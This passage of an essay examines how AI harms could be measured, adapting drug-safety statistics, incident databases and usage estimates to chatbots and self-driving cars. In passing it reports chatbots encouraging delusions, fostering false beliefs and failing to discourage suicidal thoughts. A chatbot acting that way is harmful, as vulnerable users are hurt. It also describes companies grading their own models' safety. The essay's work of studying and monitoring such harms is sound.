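For X, the ratio inside the brackets falls only from 5.6 to 4.8. For Y, with one report observed and about 0.01 expected, it falls from 94 to 2.9. The adjustment acts as if the analyst had already seen half a report where half a report was expected, so it has a much larger effect when there is only one actual report than when there are 12. The lower end of the 95% interval is about 1.3 for X and −2.2 for Y, so the screen would flag X but not Y.

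The other common Bayesian measure is the empirical Bayes geometric mean (EBGM), which the statistician William DuMouchel developed in 1999. It estimates the strength of the pull from the database instead of fixing it at half a report. The model treats each observed count as a Poisson variable whose mean is λ times the expected count, where λ is the true ratio for that pair. It assumes that the λs come from a mixture of two gamma distributions, which together allow for many ordinary pairs and a minority with a real excess. The method fits this mixture to all the pairs at once, then combines it with each pair's own count to get a distribution for that pair's λ. The EBGM is the geometric mean of that distribution. Each estimate therefore depends partly on the counts for all the other pairs, as *Flexible Empirical Bayesian Approaches to Pharmacovigilance for Simultaneous Signal Detection* (2025)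 explains. Regulators and drug companies have used the method for two decades, according to *An Old Look at Empirical Bayes* (2026), which also warns that the simplest version understates uncertainty because it treats the fitted mixture as known exactly.

Cutroneo, Sartori and colleagues (2024), in *Conducting and interpreting disproportionality analyses derived from spontaneous reporting systems*, give the usual thresholds:

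| Measure | Usual threshold | Chatbot X |
|---|---|---|
| PRR | At least 2, with a chi-square of at least 4 and at least 3 reports | 6, with a chi-square of 42 and 12 reports |
| ROR | Lower end of the 95% interval above 1, and at least 3 reports | 3.4, with 12 reports |
| IC | Lower end of the 95% interval above 0 | 1.3 |
| EBGM | Lower end of the 90% interval at least 2 | Needs the counts for every pair in the database |

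These are conventions, and some analysts require five reports instead of three. The choice of formula probably matters less than the large literature on it suggests. *A Review of Statistical Methods for Spontaneous Reporting System Data Mining* (2026) cites a comparison in which newer, more flexible Bayesian models estimated the size of an excess better than older ones but detected it about equally well. All the intervals account only for chance, not for reports that are missing, copied or prompted by the news.

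### How much goes unreported

Most harms never reach a reporting system. In *Under-reporting of adverse drug reactions* (2006), Lorna Hazell and Saad Shakir reviewed 37 studies from 12 countries. These studies had looked intensively for drug reactions, for instance by following hospital patients, and then checked how many had been reported. The median share that went unreported was 94% across the studies, and 85% for specific serious reactions to specific drugs.

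Multiplying every count by 17 would not reliably correct for under-reporting, because the middle half of the studies found under-reporting rates from 82% to 98%, which give multipliers from about 6 to 50. Reporting rates vary widely even for similar injuries. *Adverse drug reaction management in hospital settings* cites a Canadian study of toxic epidermal necrolysis, a life-threatening reaction in which the skin peels off. Only 4% of 674 episodes had reached the national programme. At one Australian centre, by contrast, staff had filed reports for about 72% of 81 patients with severe skin reactions.

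Disproportionality analysis can still work under heavy under-reporting, as long as the reporting rate is the same for every product and harm. If people report 6% of every harm with every product, the ratios are right on average and only the counts are smaller. The ratios become misleading when one pair of product and harm is reported more readily than the rest, and there is good reason to expect that. *Factors Associated with Underreporting of Adverse Drug Reactions by Health Care Professionals* (García-Abeijon, Costa and colleagues, 2023) updates an earlier review by the same team, which found that under-reporting was strongly related to what professionals knew and thought about reporting. For example, a psychiatrist who has read about chatbot delusions will ask a new patient about chatbots, but a cardiologist whose patient came in late with chest pain probably won't.

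### Publicity, lawsuits and copies

The standard example of publicity distorting a database is the false link between autism and the measles, mumps and rubella vaccine. *Charting and Sidestepping the Pitfalls of Disproportionality Analysis* (Fusaroli, Sartori and colleagues, 2025) traces it in VigiBase. Up to 1998, the database held one report of autism after the vaccine. In 1999, after a fraudulent paper, since retracted, claimed a link, it held 42, when fewer than one was expected. Other vaccines then began to show an excess of autism reports too.

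An analyst can plot the ratio month by month to see whether it jumped after a news story. This check is of limited help because real harms also get into the news. Reports about RotaShield surged after the publicity too, and the vaccine did cause bowel obstruction. The RotaShield investigators had a cluster of reports from before the announcement, and a chatbot investigator would want the same kind of evidence.

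Reports that come from lawsuits are easier to recognise. VigiBase contains 886 reports of anhedonia, the inability to feel pleasure, in patients who took the cancer drug docetaxel, where 101 were expected. Fusaroli and colleagues noticed that 95% of them listed the same seven complaints, including hair loss, discomfort and emotional distress. Only six other reports in the database had that combination. The reports almost certainly came from one court case. Without these reports, docetaxel had fewer reports of anhedonia than expected. Families are already suing chatbot makers, and a law firm that files reports for its clients from a template could produce the same pattern.

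Duplicate reports can create a false signal, and they are hard to spot because a patient, a relative, a doctor and a lawyer may each describe the same hospital stay in different words. If the 12 reports about chatbot X describe only 4 people, removing the duplicates leaves X with 4 cases in 392 reports. Its PRR drops from 6 to 2 and its chi-square from 42 to about 1, well below the threshold. Analysts use matching software to remove duplicates, but Cutroneo and colleagues say that there is no agreed best method and that some duplicates are likely to remain.

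### Signals hidden by other products

Because each product is compared with all the others, many reports about one can hide a problem with another. Suppose a rival, chatbot Z, gets heavy press coverage and 600 people report that it caused delusions. The comparison row now has 750 reports of the harm out of 30,600, or 2.5%, and X's PRR falls from 6 to 1.2 although nothing about X has changed.

When one drug accounts for many of the reports of a reaction, it can hide a signal for another drug. Pharmacologists call this masking, and it has delayed real findings. Statins, which lower cholesterol, are a well-known cause of rhabdomyolysis, a dangerous breakdown of muscle. They account for 43% of all reports of it in VigiBase. The antidepressant venlafaxine showed no excess of rhabdomyolysis reports until 2010. When Fusaroli and colleagues removed the statin reports, the excess was already visible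 in 2003, with 14 reports against 6 expected.

Researchers disagree about how often masking matters. A study of bone death in FAERS, *Glucocorticoid-centered drug spectrum of non-jaw osteonecrosis*, used 34 drugs as negative controls, meaning drugs with no expected link to the condition. Their RORs should have been near 1, but the median was 0.16, because a few other drugs supplied most of the cases. Removing the reports on bone-strengthening drugs and on some antiretrovirals that were the subject of lawsuits raised the median only to 0.38. Maignen, Hauben and colleagues (2014) concluded in *Assessing the Extent and Impact of the Masking Effect of Disproportionality Analyses* that significant masking is rare in large databases and mostly affects events that people seldom report. That is somewhat reassuring for drug regulators, who have tens of millions of reports. Masking may be a bigger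 problem in a new database of AI harms, because the database would be small, a handful of chatbots would account for most of the reports, and the most interesting harms would be seldom reported.

### A signal as the start of an inquiry

Pharmacovigilance specialists know all this, and they usually answer that a disproportionality is not meant to prove anything. They call the formula's output a "signal of disproportionate reporting" to distinguish it from a signal, which also requires some judgment that a causal link is plausible. After the screen, a clinician checks whether the harm is already known and reads the individual reports. The agency then decides whether to pay for a study. For example, the screen flagged statins for amyotrophic lateral sclerosis, a fatal nerve disease. *Exploring the complexities of disproportionality analysis in pharmacovigilance* recounts that an FDA investigation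 and later population studies found no increased risk. On this view, the system worked as intended, though the follow-up took some researchers' time.

Reading individual cases can also reveal a signal that doesn't show up in the statistics. The asthma drug montelukast has never had an excess of reports of abnormal sensitivity to light, but the Uppsala Monitoring Centre identified the link in 2009 from 16 reports in eight countries. In 15 of them, montelukast was the only suspected drug. Four patients had improved when they stopped taking it, and the problem came back in two of those four when they started again.

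This answer works well against the complaint that disproportionality produces false alarms, but it is weaker against masking and under-reporting, which keep an inquiry from starting. It also assumes that investigators have records they can use to check a signal. An agency that flagged a chatbot would have no records like those the CDC used for RotaShield, so its false alarms would take longer to clear up, and the product would remain under suspicion in the meantime.

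Some researchers don't treat the numbers as provisional. Cutroneo and colleagues cite a review of 100 published disproportionality studies, many of which overstated how strongly their results supported a causal link. A public database of chatbot reports would give researchers free data for more papers with the same flaw.

Cutroneo and colleagues recommend looking for statistical signals in voluntary reports when an injury is rare and often caused by drugs, such as certain heart-rhythm disturbances. They recommend health records for conditions that are common anyway, such as heart disease and cancer. By the same reasoning, voluntary reports suit a rare and strange delusion about a chatbot, while health records suit depression.

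### Testing which users are over-represented

*From Individual Experience to Collective Evidence* (Dai, Gradu and colleagues, 2025) proposes a test for finding groups that a system harms more than others. Its intended uses include systems that use AI to make decisions about people. Unlike disproportionality analysis, which compares products, the test compares groups of people who all use the same product, so it needs no reports about other products.

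The test flags a group when its share of the reports exceeds β times its share of the users, where β is a number above 1 that the analyst chooses. Suppose teenagers are 10% of a chatbot's users but send 17.5% of the reports. By Bayes' rule, the ratio of those shares, 1.75, is also the rate at which teenagers send reports divided by the rate for all users. Each rate is the product of two things, how often people are harmed and how many reports arrive per harm. So:

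share of reports ÷ share of users = relative risk × relative reporting

Here the relative risk is the teenagers' rate of harm divided by the average rate for all users. Relative reporting is their number of reports per harm, including false reports, divided by the average for all users. If the analyst can assume that relative reporting is at most 1.25, then the relative risk is at least 1.75 ÷ 1.25 = 1.4, which means teenagers are harmed at least 40% more often than the average user.

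The algebra is sound, but the result depends on an assumption about how readily teenagers report harms. If they send twice as many reports per harm as the average user, the same 17.5% guarantees a relative risk of only 0.875, which is no evidence of extra harm. The analyst can't determine from the reports whether 1.25 or 2 is closer to the truth. But a critic who thinks the flag is spurious now has to say how much more readily teenagers would have to report, and a survey could check that.

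An analyst who tests after each new report will eventually see a fluke. Dai and colleagues therefore use sequential tests, which keep the chance of ever raising a false alarm below a fixed level, α, however long the analyst keeps looking. One version works like a bet that a group is over-represented, with a starting stake of 1. If teenagers are 10% of users and β = 1.75, their allowed share of reports is 17.5%. At the largest bet the method permits, each report from a teenager multiplies the stake by 1.825 and each report from anyone else multiplies it by 0.825. If the true share is exactly 17.5%, the stake stays level on average, since 0.175 × 1.825 + 0.825 × 0.825 = 1. A very large stake is therefore evidence that the true share is higher.

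The stake needed to flag a group depends on how many groups the analyst is watching. With 29 groups and α = 0.1, it must reach 29 ÷ 0.1 = 290. If a group is within its allowed share, the chance that its stake ever reaches 290 is at most 1 in 290, so the chance of a false alarm for any of the 29 groups is at most 10%. If 35% of reports really came from teenagers, reaching 290 would typically take between 60 and 70 reports.

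### The myocarditis replay

The COVID-19 vaccines made by Pfizer and Moderna can cause myocarditis, an inflammation of the heart muscle, mainly in young men. To see how soon the test would have found this group, Dai and colleagues ran it on the VAERS reports that mentioned myocarditis after a COVID-19 vaccine, in the order they arrived in 2021. They divided people by sex and age into 29 groups, set α at 0.1, and estimated each group's share of the vaccinated by multiplying the CDC's separate coverage figures for age and sex.

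With β = 2, men aged 18 to 29 were the first group flagged by all three versions of the test:

| Version of the test | Men 18–29 flagged | Boys 12–17 flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Approximate Z-test | After 34 reports (February 22) | After 256 reports (May 10) |
| Betting test | After 61 reports (March 23) | After 241 reports (May 8) |
| Exact Z-test | After 69 reports (March 28) | After 530 reports (May 30) |

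The earliest date comes from the approximate test, which has the weakest guarantee against false alarms because it controls them properly only when there are many reports. Stricter settings delayed the result but did not change it. At β = 3, the three tests flagged young men between March 30 and April 20. Boys were flagged later, partly because regulators did not authorise a vaccine for ages 12 to 15 until May 10.

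A CDC working group on vaccine safety reviewed the reports of myocarditis on May 17, 2021, seven to twelve weeks after the flags for young men appeared. The FDA added a warning to the vaccines' fact sheets on June 25, three to four months after the flags.

That comparison makes the test look better than it is, because the agencies had to confirm the diagnoses and estimate how many cases would have occurred by coincidence, and the test does neither. Young men get myocarditis more often than other people even without a vaccine, so they would be over-represented in the reports even if every case were coincidental. The researchers also used a low threshold, β = 2, which assumes that no group sends mistaken reports at more than twice the average rate of all reports. Under that assumption, a flag shows that the group has some true cases, but not how many.

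The researchers also had the benefit of hindsight, since they knew to look at myocarditis. They suggest that the case studies doctors published in early 2021 might have prompted an administrator to do the same. That is fair, but the test would then follow up on case reports rather than replace them. An administrator without that hint would have had to watch every kind of injury. Watching 1,000 injuries in 29 groups raises the required stake from 290 to 290,000, but because the stake grows by multiplication, reaching that level takes only a little over twice as many reports. Many of the extra flags, however, would be true but useless. Older people would be over-represented in reports of strokes, for example, whatever the vaccine did.

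Dai and colleagues also tested the method on home loans, where they could check its results. In 2019 *The Markup*, an American news organisation, had found racial disparities in mortgage approvals that remained after it accounted for applicants' finances. The researchers took 183,000 rejected applications to three large lenders and considered 115 groups defined by race, sex and age. They defined the harm as rejection despite a healthy ratio of debt to income. No reporting system existed, so they simulated three versions of one. Applicants with healthy finances were the most likely to complain in the first, everyone complained in the second, and applicants in the worst financial shape complained most in the third.

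At β = 1.2, the betting test raised its first alarm after an average of about 400 to 640 reports, depending on who complained. The groups it flagged had in fact been harmed more, at 1.65 to 1.70 times the average rate. This is encouraging because that setting assumes no group over-reports, while some simulated groups sent up to 2.7 times as many reports per harm as the average. But the algebra doesn't guarantee this result when its assumption fails by that much, so the result came from the data and might not carry over to another system. At the more cautious setting of β = 1.8, the same test needed between 4,600 and 16,400 reports on average, and the exact Z-test never raised an alarm when financially healthy applicants complained most. The simulated applicants were also much more likely to report harm than real patients are. In the two versions where not everyone harmed sent a report, between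 10% and 90% did.

### What reports about AI would have to contain

Both methods count reports, so someone must decide when two reports describe the same kind of harm. Drug agencies use the MedDRA dictionary for this, but mistakes still happen. Fusaroli and colleagues mention that coders working from Italian can confuse delirium with delusion because the words look alike. That confusion would matter in a database of chatbot harms. Terms can also be too narrow. The cancer therapy tisagenlecleucel, which weakens the immune system, showed no excess under "respiratory tract infection", with 3 reports against 2 expected. An excess appeared when the analysts added pneumonia, sinusitis and related terms. For AI, coders would also need terms for what the product did, such as encouraging a false belief or giving a wrong dose, which medical dictionaries lack.

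Disproportionality analysis also needs suitable comparison products. Insulin shows an excess of strokes compared with all other drugs because the people who take it have diabetes, which causes strokes. The excess disappears when the comparison is limited to reports on diabetic patients. Similarly, a companion app will have more reports of loneliness and despair than a coding assistant because lonely people seek it out. It should be compared with other companion apps, but there may be only a few, and if they all cause the same harm, none will stand out.

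The Dai test avoids that problem, but it requires an estimate of each group's share of users. The CDC could estimate this for vaccines because clinics record whom they vaccinate. Chatbot users are harder to count by group because people share accounts, use chatbots without logging in and give false ages. If teenagers account for 17.5% of reports and are really 14% of users, not 10%, they are over-represented by a factor of 1.25 instead of 1.75, and the guaranteed relative risk falls from 1.4 to 1. Surveys could reduce the error, but they would have to be repeated often because the user population changes quickly. They would also have to measure how much people use chatbots, since a teenager who chats for six hours a day has more opportunity to be harmed than one who asks for homework help once a week.

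### Which version, and whose

A more basic objection is that "chatbot X" may not be one product, because companies change their models often, sometimes without telling anyone. Suppose X receives 10,000 reports in a year, 200 of them about a faulty version that ran for one week. Ten of those 200 reports name the harm, compared with 0.5% of X's other reports and of reports about other products. The PRR is 10 for the faulty version but 1.2 for X over the whole year, with 59 reports of the harm out of 10,000, so an analysis of the full year would miss the problem.

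The remedy is to record the version with each report. Vaccine reports have a space for the lot number for much the same reason. Few users know which model they were talking to, but a report button inside the chatbot could automatically attach a version identifier that the company logs with every conversation. The identifier would also have to cover the hidden instructions a company gives its chatbot and the filters around it, because these affect the answers too. The date alone would not be enough, because companies try out variants on only some users.

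However, identifying versions more finely leaves fewer reports about each, which brings back the problem of small numbers. A variant with 20 reports, one of them naming the harm, also has a PRR of 10, but it gives no signal after shrinkage. Analysts could group versions that behave alike, but they would have to choose the groups before looking at the harms. Otherwise, they could draw the boundaries around whichever cluster they liked.

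Personalised answers raise a more serious objection. Even users of the same version read different words, and a chatbot that remembers earlier conversations may drift towards each user's preoccupations. But patients also respond differently to the same drug, depending on their age, genes and other medicines, and pharmacovigilance manages with averages. An average is good enough for deciding whether a product as sold does harm, but it is less help in deciding what to fix. If the danger comes from very long conversations with memory switched on, reports should record conversation length and the memory setting, so that analysts can compare users by those instead of by product name.

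### Aggregated individual reporting

Jessica Dai and two of her co-authors on the test, Inioluwa Deborah Raji and Benjamin Recht, worked with Irene Chen to propose a general scheme for such systems, which they call aggregated individual reporting. In their definition, people affected by one specific AI system report their own experiences with it, an administrator combines the reports over time, and certain patterns lead to action. News-based incident databases don't qualify, because they collect separate events involving any AI system. Dai and colleagues know of no public reporting system for AI in mainstream use that meets the definition.

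Dai and colleagues argue for combining reports by contrasting the US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau with VAERS. The bureau forwards each complaint about a bank to that bank, which has to respond to the customer. As far as they know, the bureau has never acted on a pattern across complaints, although academics have found worrying ones in its data. VAERS staff constantly look for patterns but do little for the person who reports. The researchers see a similar contrast in complaints about ChatGPT. Twitter posts about the GPT-4o update added up to a visible pattern, and OpenAI acted on it. Reddit accounts of relatives with "spiritual delusions" remained individual stories, and OpenAI had published no comparable response. The researchers admit that the delusions were also a harder problem, which a rollback would not have solved.

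The proposal leaves open who should run the system, and the choice affects the problem of versions. A company that collects reports about its own chatbot knows when it changed the model, can check the transcript and can withdraw a bad update the same day, but it can also ignore or hide what it finds. An outside body has no such conflict of interest, but it would know almost nothing beyond what the reports contain. It also might not last, because most outside audits depend on grants. Dai and colleagues give the example of UberCheats, a browser extension for checking drivers' pay that no longer exists. An organisation that buys the product falls between the two. The researchers describe a hospital system that collects clinicians' corrections to an AI tool for writing up appointments, and has the standing to complain to the maker. People who use a chatbot on their own at home have no organisation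 to do this for them.

Organised campaigns could also distort the data. People already flood films and restaurants with hostile reviews, and a rival or an angry fan community could do the same to a chatbot. Requiring verified accounts and attached transcripts would make this harder, but it would reduce privacy. It would probably also discourage reports from people whose transcripts are the most private, such as those that reveal delusions or suicidal thoughts.

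## Incident counts, company data and the missing number of users

Public claims that AI is doing more harm often rely on incident databases, which editors or software compile mostly from news reports. In *Time*, Booth (2026) cited one database's 50% yearly rise in reported incidents between 2022 and 2024 as a sign that AI's potential for harm had become clearer. But incident counts, like counts of reports to a drug agency, could also rise because of wider use or more press coverage, and the databases don't record how much people use AI. Two papers from 2026, which share three authors, try to account for usage with public proxies, such as miles driven, and figures that AI companies have published about their own users.

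### How news stories become incidents

Anyone can send a report to the AI Incident Database, run by the non-profit Responsible AI Collaborative. Human editors decide whether each report describes a new incident or belongs with an earlier one, and by mid-November 2026 they had numbered incidents up to 1828. In May 2026, the group's director, Sean McGregor, used the number of underlying reports, most of them news articles, in the title of a talk, *The Next 6,173 AI Incident Reports*. *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* (Mengesha, Owen and colleagues, 2026) found that just 123 named contributors had sent in 4,932 of 5,866 submissions.

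The count also depends on the editors' own research. One editor, Daniel Atherton, noticed reports of AI-generated videos around an election in Kosovo and searched the local press for earlier cases. Incidents from Kosovo then formed a large cluster among the 148 added between May and July 2026. In *AI Incident Roundup*, Atherton (2026) warns readers not to treat such clusters as measures of how often harm occurs.

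The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), an intergovernmental body of mostly wealthy countries, collects AI incidents automatically from the news, as described in its *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor*. A news service groups articles from around the world into events, about 1,000 of which involve AI each day. Language models sort these events into incidents (AI led to harm), hazards (AI could plausibly lead to harm) and unrelated news. The models then label the individual articles, and the event takes the most common label. New articles join an event for four days. Later articles about the same harm are likely to become separate incidents, so a death, the family's lawsuit and the settlement could count as three.

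The OECD has used this method only since November 2024 and has been reclassifying older entries, so a trend that crosses that date may partly reflect the change in method.

On December 3, 2026, the OECD's *AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* listed about 19,565 incidents and hazards. The previous day's entries included a lawsuit accusing OpenAI of training ChatGPT on a company's product database, and a warning from Elon Musk that AI could wipe out humanity, which the software classified as a hazard with "Physical (death)" as the type of harm. A single entry can also cover many people. The entry *AI Chatbots Linked to Worsening Mental Health Symptoms in Vulnerable Patients* is about a study of 54,000 Danish psychiatric patients. It counts as one incident, as does a fake photograph of two South Korean actors on a date.

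Mengesha and colleagues searched both collections for American cases in which a chatbot had encouraged suicide or self-harm, or failed to discourage it. They found eight matches in the OECD monitor for 2024 and 77 for 2025. After they removed duplicates and articles about a general pattern rather than a single event, one case remained for 2024 and three for 2025.

In the AI Incident Database, a language model found two matching incidents for 2024 and 12 for 2025, and estimated how many harms each one involved. The estimated total rose from 2 harms in 2024 to between 10,014 and 110,025 in 2025. Six of the 2025 incidents were about individuals, three were about safety tests, and three were composite stories. Two of the composite stories accounted for almost all of the increase, and one of those two was about OpenAI's own figure for how many users show signs of suicidal thoughts. Publishing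 such a figure can therefore make a company's product look thousands of times more harmful than it did the year before.

Most harms never become news. Mengesha and colleagues describe six filters between a harm and an incident database. Someone has to notice the harm, recognise that AI played a part, make a record and pass it on, and then the database has to pick up the report and accept it as within its scope. If half of the remaining cases passed each filter, only 1 in 64 would reach the database. Sudden, dramatic harms to English speakers are the most likely to get through, and slow or diffuse harms are the least likely. The OECD's paper *Trends in AI incidents and hazards reported by the media* accordingly sorts the monitor's entries into 14 themes and tracks each theme's share of media coverage.

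### Six phases and three corrections

During an epidemic, health agencies also work with late and incomplete counts. They often can't say how many people are infected, but they can judge whether the epidemic is starting, growing or levelling off, and act on that. Abraham, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens*, propose doing the same for each type of AI harm. They define six phases:

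| Phase | Pattern of incidents |
|---|---|
| No evidenced occurrence | Nobody has recorded any, which may only mean that nobody looked |
| Rare occurrence | Scattered cases, at a low rate for the amount of use |
| Rapid expansion, unmitigated | Incidents grow faster than use |
| Endemic, unmitigated | The rate settles at a high level |
| Endemic, mitigated | Incidents continue, but at a lower rate and with less severe harm |
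| Rare, mitigated | Incidents are few and mild, because controls work |

A harm can also return to an earlier phase, for example if a safeguard stops working. The phases are meant to help regulators decide what to do. A rare harm might need only monitoring, while a rapidly expanding one would justify an immediate investigation.

Abraham and colleagues make up to three corrections to the raw counts before they assign a phase. The first, which epidemiologists call nowcasting, adjusts for delays in logging incidents. If editors have logged four incidents for last month, and in the past they had logged only half of a month's incidents by this point, the best estimate for the month is eight. The second correction divides the incidents by some measure of use. The third estimates how much of the rise and fall in incidents follows public attention, measured by Google searches, and removes it.

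A simple rule then assigns each month to a phase, based on how many standard deviations the month's figure lies from the long-run average and whether the figure has been rising over three months. The cut-offs are a matter of judgment, and the researchers say other analysts might draw them differently.

### The test against California's collision reports

Self-driving cars are one of the few AI products for which researchers can check incident counts against official reports. California requires companies that test them on public roads to report every collision within ten days and to disclose the miles they drive. Abraham and colleagues compared these reports with 75 self-driving incidents from the AI Incident Database.

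The two monthly series were only weakly correlated, at 0.123, where 0 means no linear relationship and 1 a perfect one. Late newspaper coverage did not seem to explain this. Shifting one series by a few months should have corrected for a delay, but the best shift, two months, raised the correlation only to 0.199, which was still not statistically significant.

The researchers then put each month into a phase twice, once from the news-based incidents and once from the official collisions. The phases matched in 13 of 85 months, or 15.3%, when chance alone would have produced 9.7%. Cohen's kappa expresses agreement beyond chance as a share of the most that was possible:

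κ = (0.153 − 0.097) ÷ (1 − 0.097) = 0.062

A kappa of 0 is what guessing would achieve, and 1 is perfect agreement. (The paper dates the overlap from January 2019 to February 2025, which is 74 months, so either the dates or the count of 85 must be wrong.)

Part of this failure was unavoidable. The database had no incidents in 46 of the 85 months, while California had at least one collision every month, so those 46 months could not match. The result was still poor but slightly better in the other 39 months, when the phases matched 13 times, against about 8 expected by chance. The two sources also cover different events. The news-based series includes incidents outside California, incidents involving Tesla cars with a human driver in charge, and a case in which the navigation app Waze sent drivers towards a wildfire. The weak correlation therefore does not show how well more carefully selected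 news reports would track California's collisions.

The test also did not use all three corrections in full. The researchers had mileage data only from December 2020 to November 2024, so they classified raw counts for earlier months. They did not adjust for media attention because they judged that coverage surged only briefly after fatal crashes. Better data might have improved the phase classifications, but the data for most types of AI harm are worse.

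The case of the robotaxi company Cruise is stronger evidence against relying on the news. In October 2023 one of its cars struck a pedestrian and dragged her about 20 feet, and the company suspended operations. Its collisions in the official record fell from between six and eight a month to almost none. In the incident database, the average for self-driving incidents rose slightly over the next six months because journalists were writing about Cruise. The rise was small enough to be chance, but a regulator relying on the database would have had no sign that the suspension had worked.

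Mileage could also change the interpretation of incident counts. Between December 2020 and November 2024, the database recorded 39 incidents and companies drove 23.4 million autonomous miles in California, a rate of 1.67 incidents per million miles. The monthly count stayed roughly flat while the rate per mile fell gradually. Abraham and colleagues take this as a sign that more driving, rather than greater danger, explains the incidents. They may be right, but the fall in the rate was not statistically significant (p = 0.274).

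### Experts in place of a formula

Abraham and colleagues conclude that no formula applied to the database alone can determine the phase. They want people who know the technology to judge it, with the statistics as one input. Health agencies already work partly this way. In the RotaShield investigation, CDC staff weighed three weak sources in a way no formula would have.

Abraham and colleagues read the self-driving reports themselves to show that experts could find turning points in them. They excluded the Tesla cases, focused on California, and assumed that companies rarely make their cars more dangerous, so the number of incidents would depend mainly on miles driven. They identified three turning points: the first incident involving Waymo's cars in February 2016, Cruise's arrival by June 2022, and Cruise's exit in October 2023. They write in the conference abstract that expert reading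 "recovers regime boundaries the statistics miss".

This is weak support for expert panels, because no panel took part. The readers were the authors, who knew the industry's history and had the official record to hand. They say they left out company safety reports, but nobody can set aside the knowledge that Cruise stopped driving in October 2023. They also assumed that the cars were not getting more dangerous, so their method could not have detected an increase in danger. They acknowledge that they found changes in where and how much companies drove, not changes in risk.

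A proper test would need fairly few resources. Several experts could independently read news reports about another product, without having seen its official data, and date any changes in risk. If they disagreed, the organisers would know that the method was unreliable before they looked at the official data.

### GitHub stars as a measure of use

Incidents involving deepfakes, which are fake images, videos or voices of real people, are harder to assess than those involving cars because no official record of them exists. People still want verdicts. In February 2026 a roundup by Atherton described deepfake-enabled fraud as "now a default business model". Four days later *The Guardian* reported on it under a headline that credited a "study". Abraham and colleagues cite this episode to show how much weight even an informal statement from the database can carry.

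They analysed 296 deepfake incidents from March 2017 to September 2025. As a stand-in for use they took stars on GitHub, a website where programmers share code and can star projects they like. They added up the stars of eight popular deepfake tools and halved the weight of each star every 24 months, because old tools fall out of use. Their model of the expected number of incidents in month *t* was, in simplified form:

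expected incidents = star index × exp(*a* + *b*·*t* + *c*·*t*² + *d*·Google searches)

The researchers then looked for lasting changes in the gap between actual and expected incidents. They found one in March 2022, and for the next 43 months incidents were, on average, above the expected level. They concluded that deepfake harm had become endemic, and that international agreements and laws had done little to reduce it.

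Giving a star takes one click and mostly shows that a programmer was interested. Stars don't count the fraudster who pays for a voice-cloning service or the thousands of people who see the resulting advertisement. The choice of denominator made a large difference in 2025. From February to September that year, the database recorded 13.2 deepfake incidents a month, the most ever, but in a more detailed version of the analysis those months came out close to average because stars had risen too. Abraham and colleagues say they don't know whether the risk had returned to normal or the star index had grown faster than the risk.

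Because the formula includes time, it treats gradual growth in danger as expected and counts only departures from the fitted curve as excess risk. A harm could therefore get steadily worse for years without triggering an alarm.

The explanation for March 2022 also fits poorly, because the paper attributes the change to the release of two face-swapping tools, Roop and FaceFusion, that appeared on GitHub only in 2023. The finding of one lasting shift held under changes to most of the settings. However, the six-phase rule classed the same 43 months as "endemic, mitigated", and the researchers switched to "unmitigated" because they knew of no measure that had reduced the harm. A regulator would leave a policy alone under the first label and replace it under the second.

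McGregor, a co-author, summed up the attempt at nowcasting in May as "possible! But also super hard".

### Asking a narrower question

Mengesha and colleagues start with the question instead of the database. An analyst must fill in a sentence with four parts: among these subjects, given this opportunity for harm, how many risk events occur in this period? It works much like the case definition in an outbreak investigation. The analyst then estimates two things for each of two periods, the amount of harm and the exposure, meaning the opportunities for the harm to occur. How much confidence each estimate deserves depends on its tier:

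| Tier | Source of the estimate |
|---|---|
| 1 | Direct measurement from an authoritative source, such as official crash reports |
| 2 | A combination of partial sources and stand-ins |
| 3 | A range that experts consider plausible |
| 4 | None: the range spans more than a factor of 100, or the experts can't agree |

The conclusion is only as reliable as the weaker of the two estimates. Dividing harm by exposure gives a rate, and the directions of the rate and the exposure together give one of four trajectories:

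| | Rate of harm rising | Rate of harm falling |
|---|---|---|
| **Exposure rising** | Escalating | Mitigating |
| **Exposure falling** | Concentrating | Receding |

The method works best where both incidents and use have been counted. American companies filed 537 federal crash reports about self-driving cars for 2024 and 1,021 for 2025, while the distance those cars drove rose from an estimated 57 million miles to 187 million. Crashes nearly doubled, but the rate fell from 9.4 to 5.4 per million miles, so the method classifies the trajectory as "mitigating".

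For deepfake investment scams, by contrast, Mengesha and colleagues declined to give an answer. The FBI received about 73,000 complaints of investment fraud for 2025, up from 48,000, and about 4,400 of these 2025 complaints mentioned AI. But nobody counts the fraudulent offers that people ignore, so the researchers could not determine whether scams were becoming more effective or merely more common. Abraham and colleagues had much the same problem when they used GitHub stars.

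### Twelve million conversations about suicide

The researchers' main example is the number of conversations in which Americans seek support from a chatbot about suicidal thoughts or self-harm and the chatbot encourages those thoughts or fails to discourage them. Nobody has published that number, so the researchers estimated it in steps.

They began with ChatGPT's weekly users, who numbered 140 million worldwide in January 2024. About 18% were American, and ChatGPT had roughly 75% of web traffic to the main AI platforms, so they estimated that 140 × 0.18 ÷ 0.75 ≈ 34 million people in the United States used chatbots each week. For December 2025, the same calculation gave 243 million.

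OpenAI reported in October 2025 that around 0.15% of ChatGPT's weekly users have conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. Applying that rate to the American figures gives about 50,000 people a week at the start of 2024 and 365,000 a week at the end of 2025. The yearly totals are about 4 million conversations in 2024 and 12 million in 2025.

The last step was to estimate the share of bad answers. OpenAI had also graded its models' responses in difficult conversations about suicide and self-harm. From these grades, Mengesha and colleagues estimated that responses failed 60% of the time until July 2025, 20% in August and September, after the release of GPT-5, and 8% from October, after an update.

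| | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Relevant conversations | 4 million | 12 million |
| Conversations with a failing response | 2.4 million | 4 million |
| Share that failed | 60% | 33% |

Failing responses rose by two thirds while the share that failed nearly halved, so the trajectory is again "mitigating".

However, the fall from 60% to 33% comes entirely from OpenAI's grading of its own models. The estimated failure rate did not change between January 2024 and July 2025, then dropped twice, on the dates when OpenAI changed its model. If it had stayed at 60%, there would have been 7.2 million failing responses in 2025 and no improvement. OpenAI may well have graded fairly, but it chose the test conversations and decided what counted as a good answer, and outsiders can't repeat the test on real conversations.

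The researchers also applied these grades to every other chatbot. But ChatGPT's share of use was falling, to around 60% by the end of 2025, and chatbots from companies such as Google and Character.AI did not switch to GPT-5 in August. If the other chatbots had 40% of use from August on and still failed 60% of the time, the share of failing responses for all of 2025 would be about 44% instead of 33%, and the total would be more than 5 million. The improvement would then be about three fifths as large. If the other chatbots were better than GPT-4o to begin with, both years' figures would be too high.

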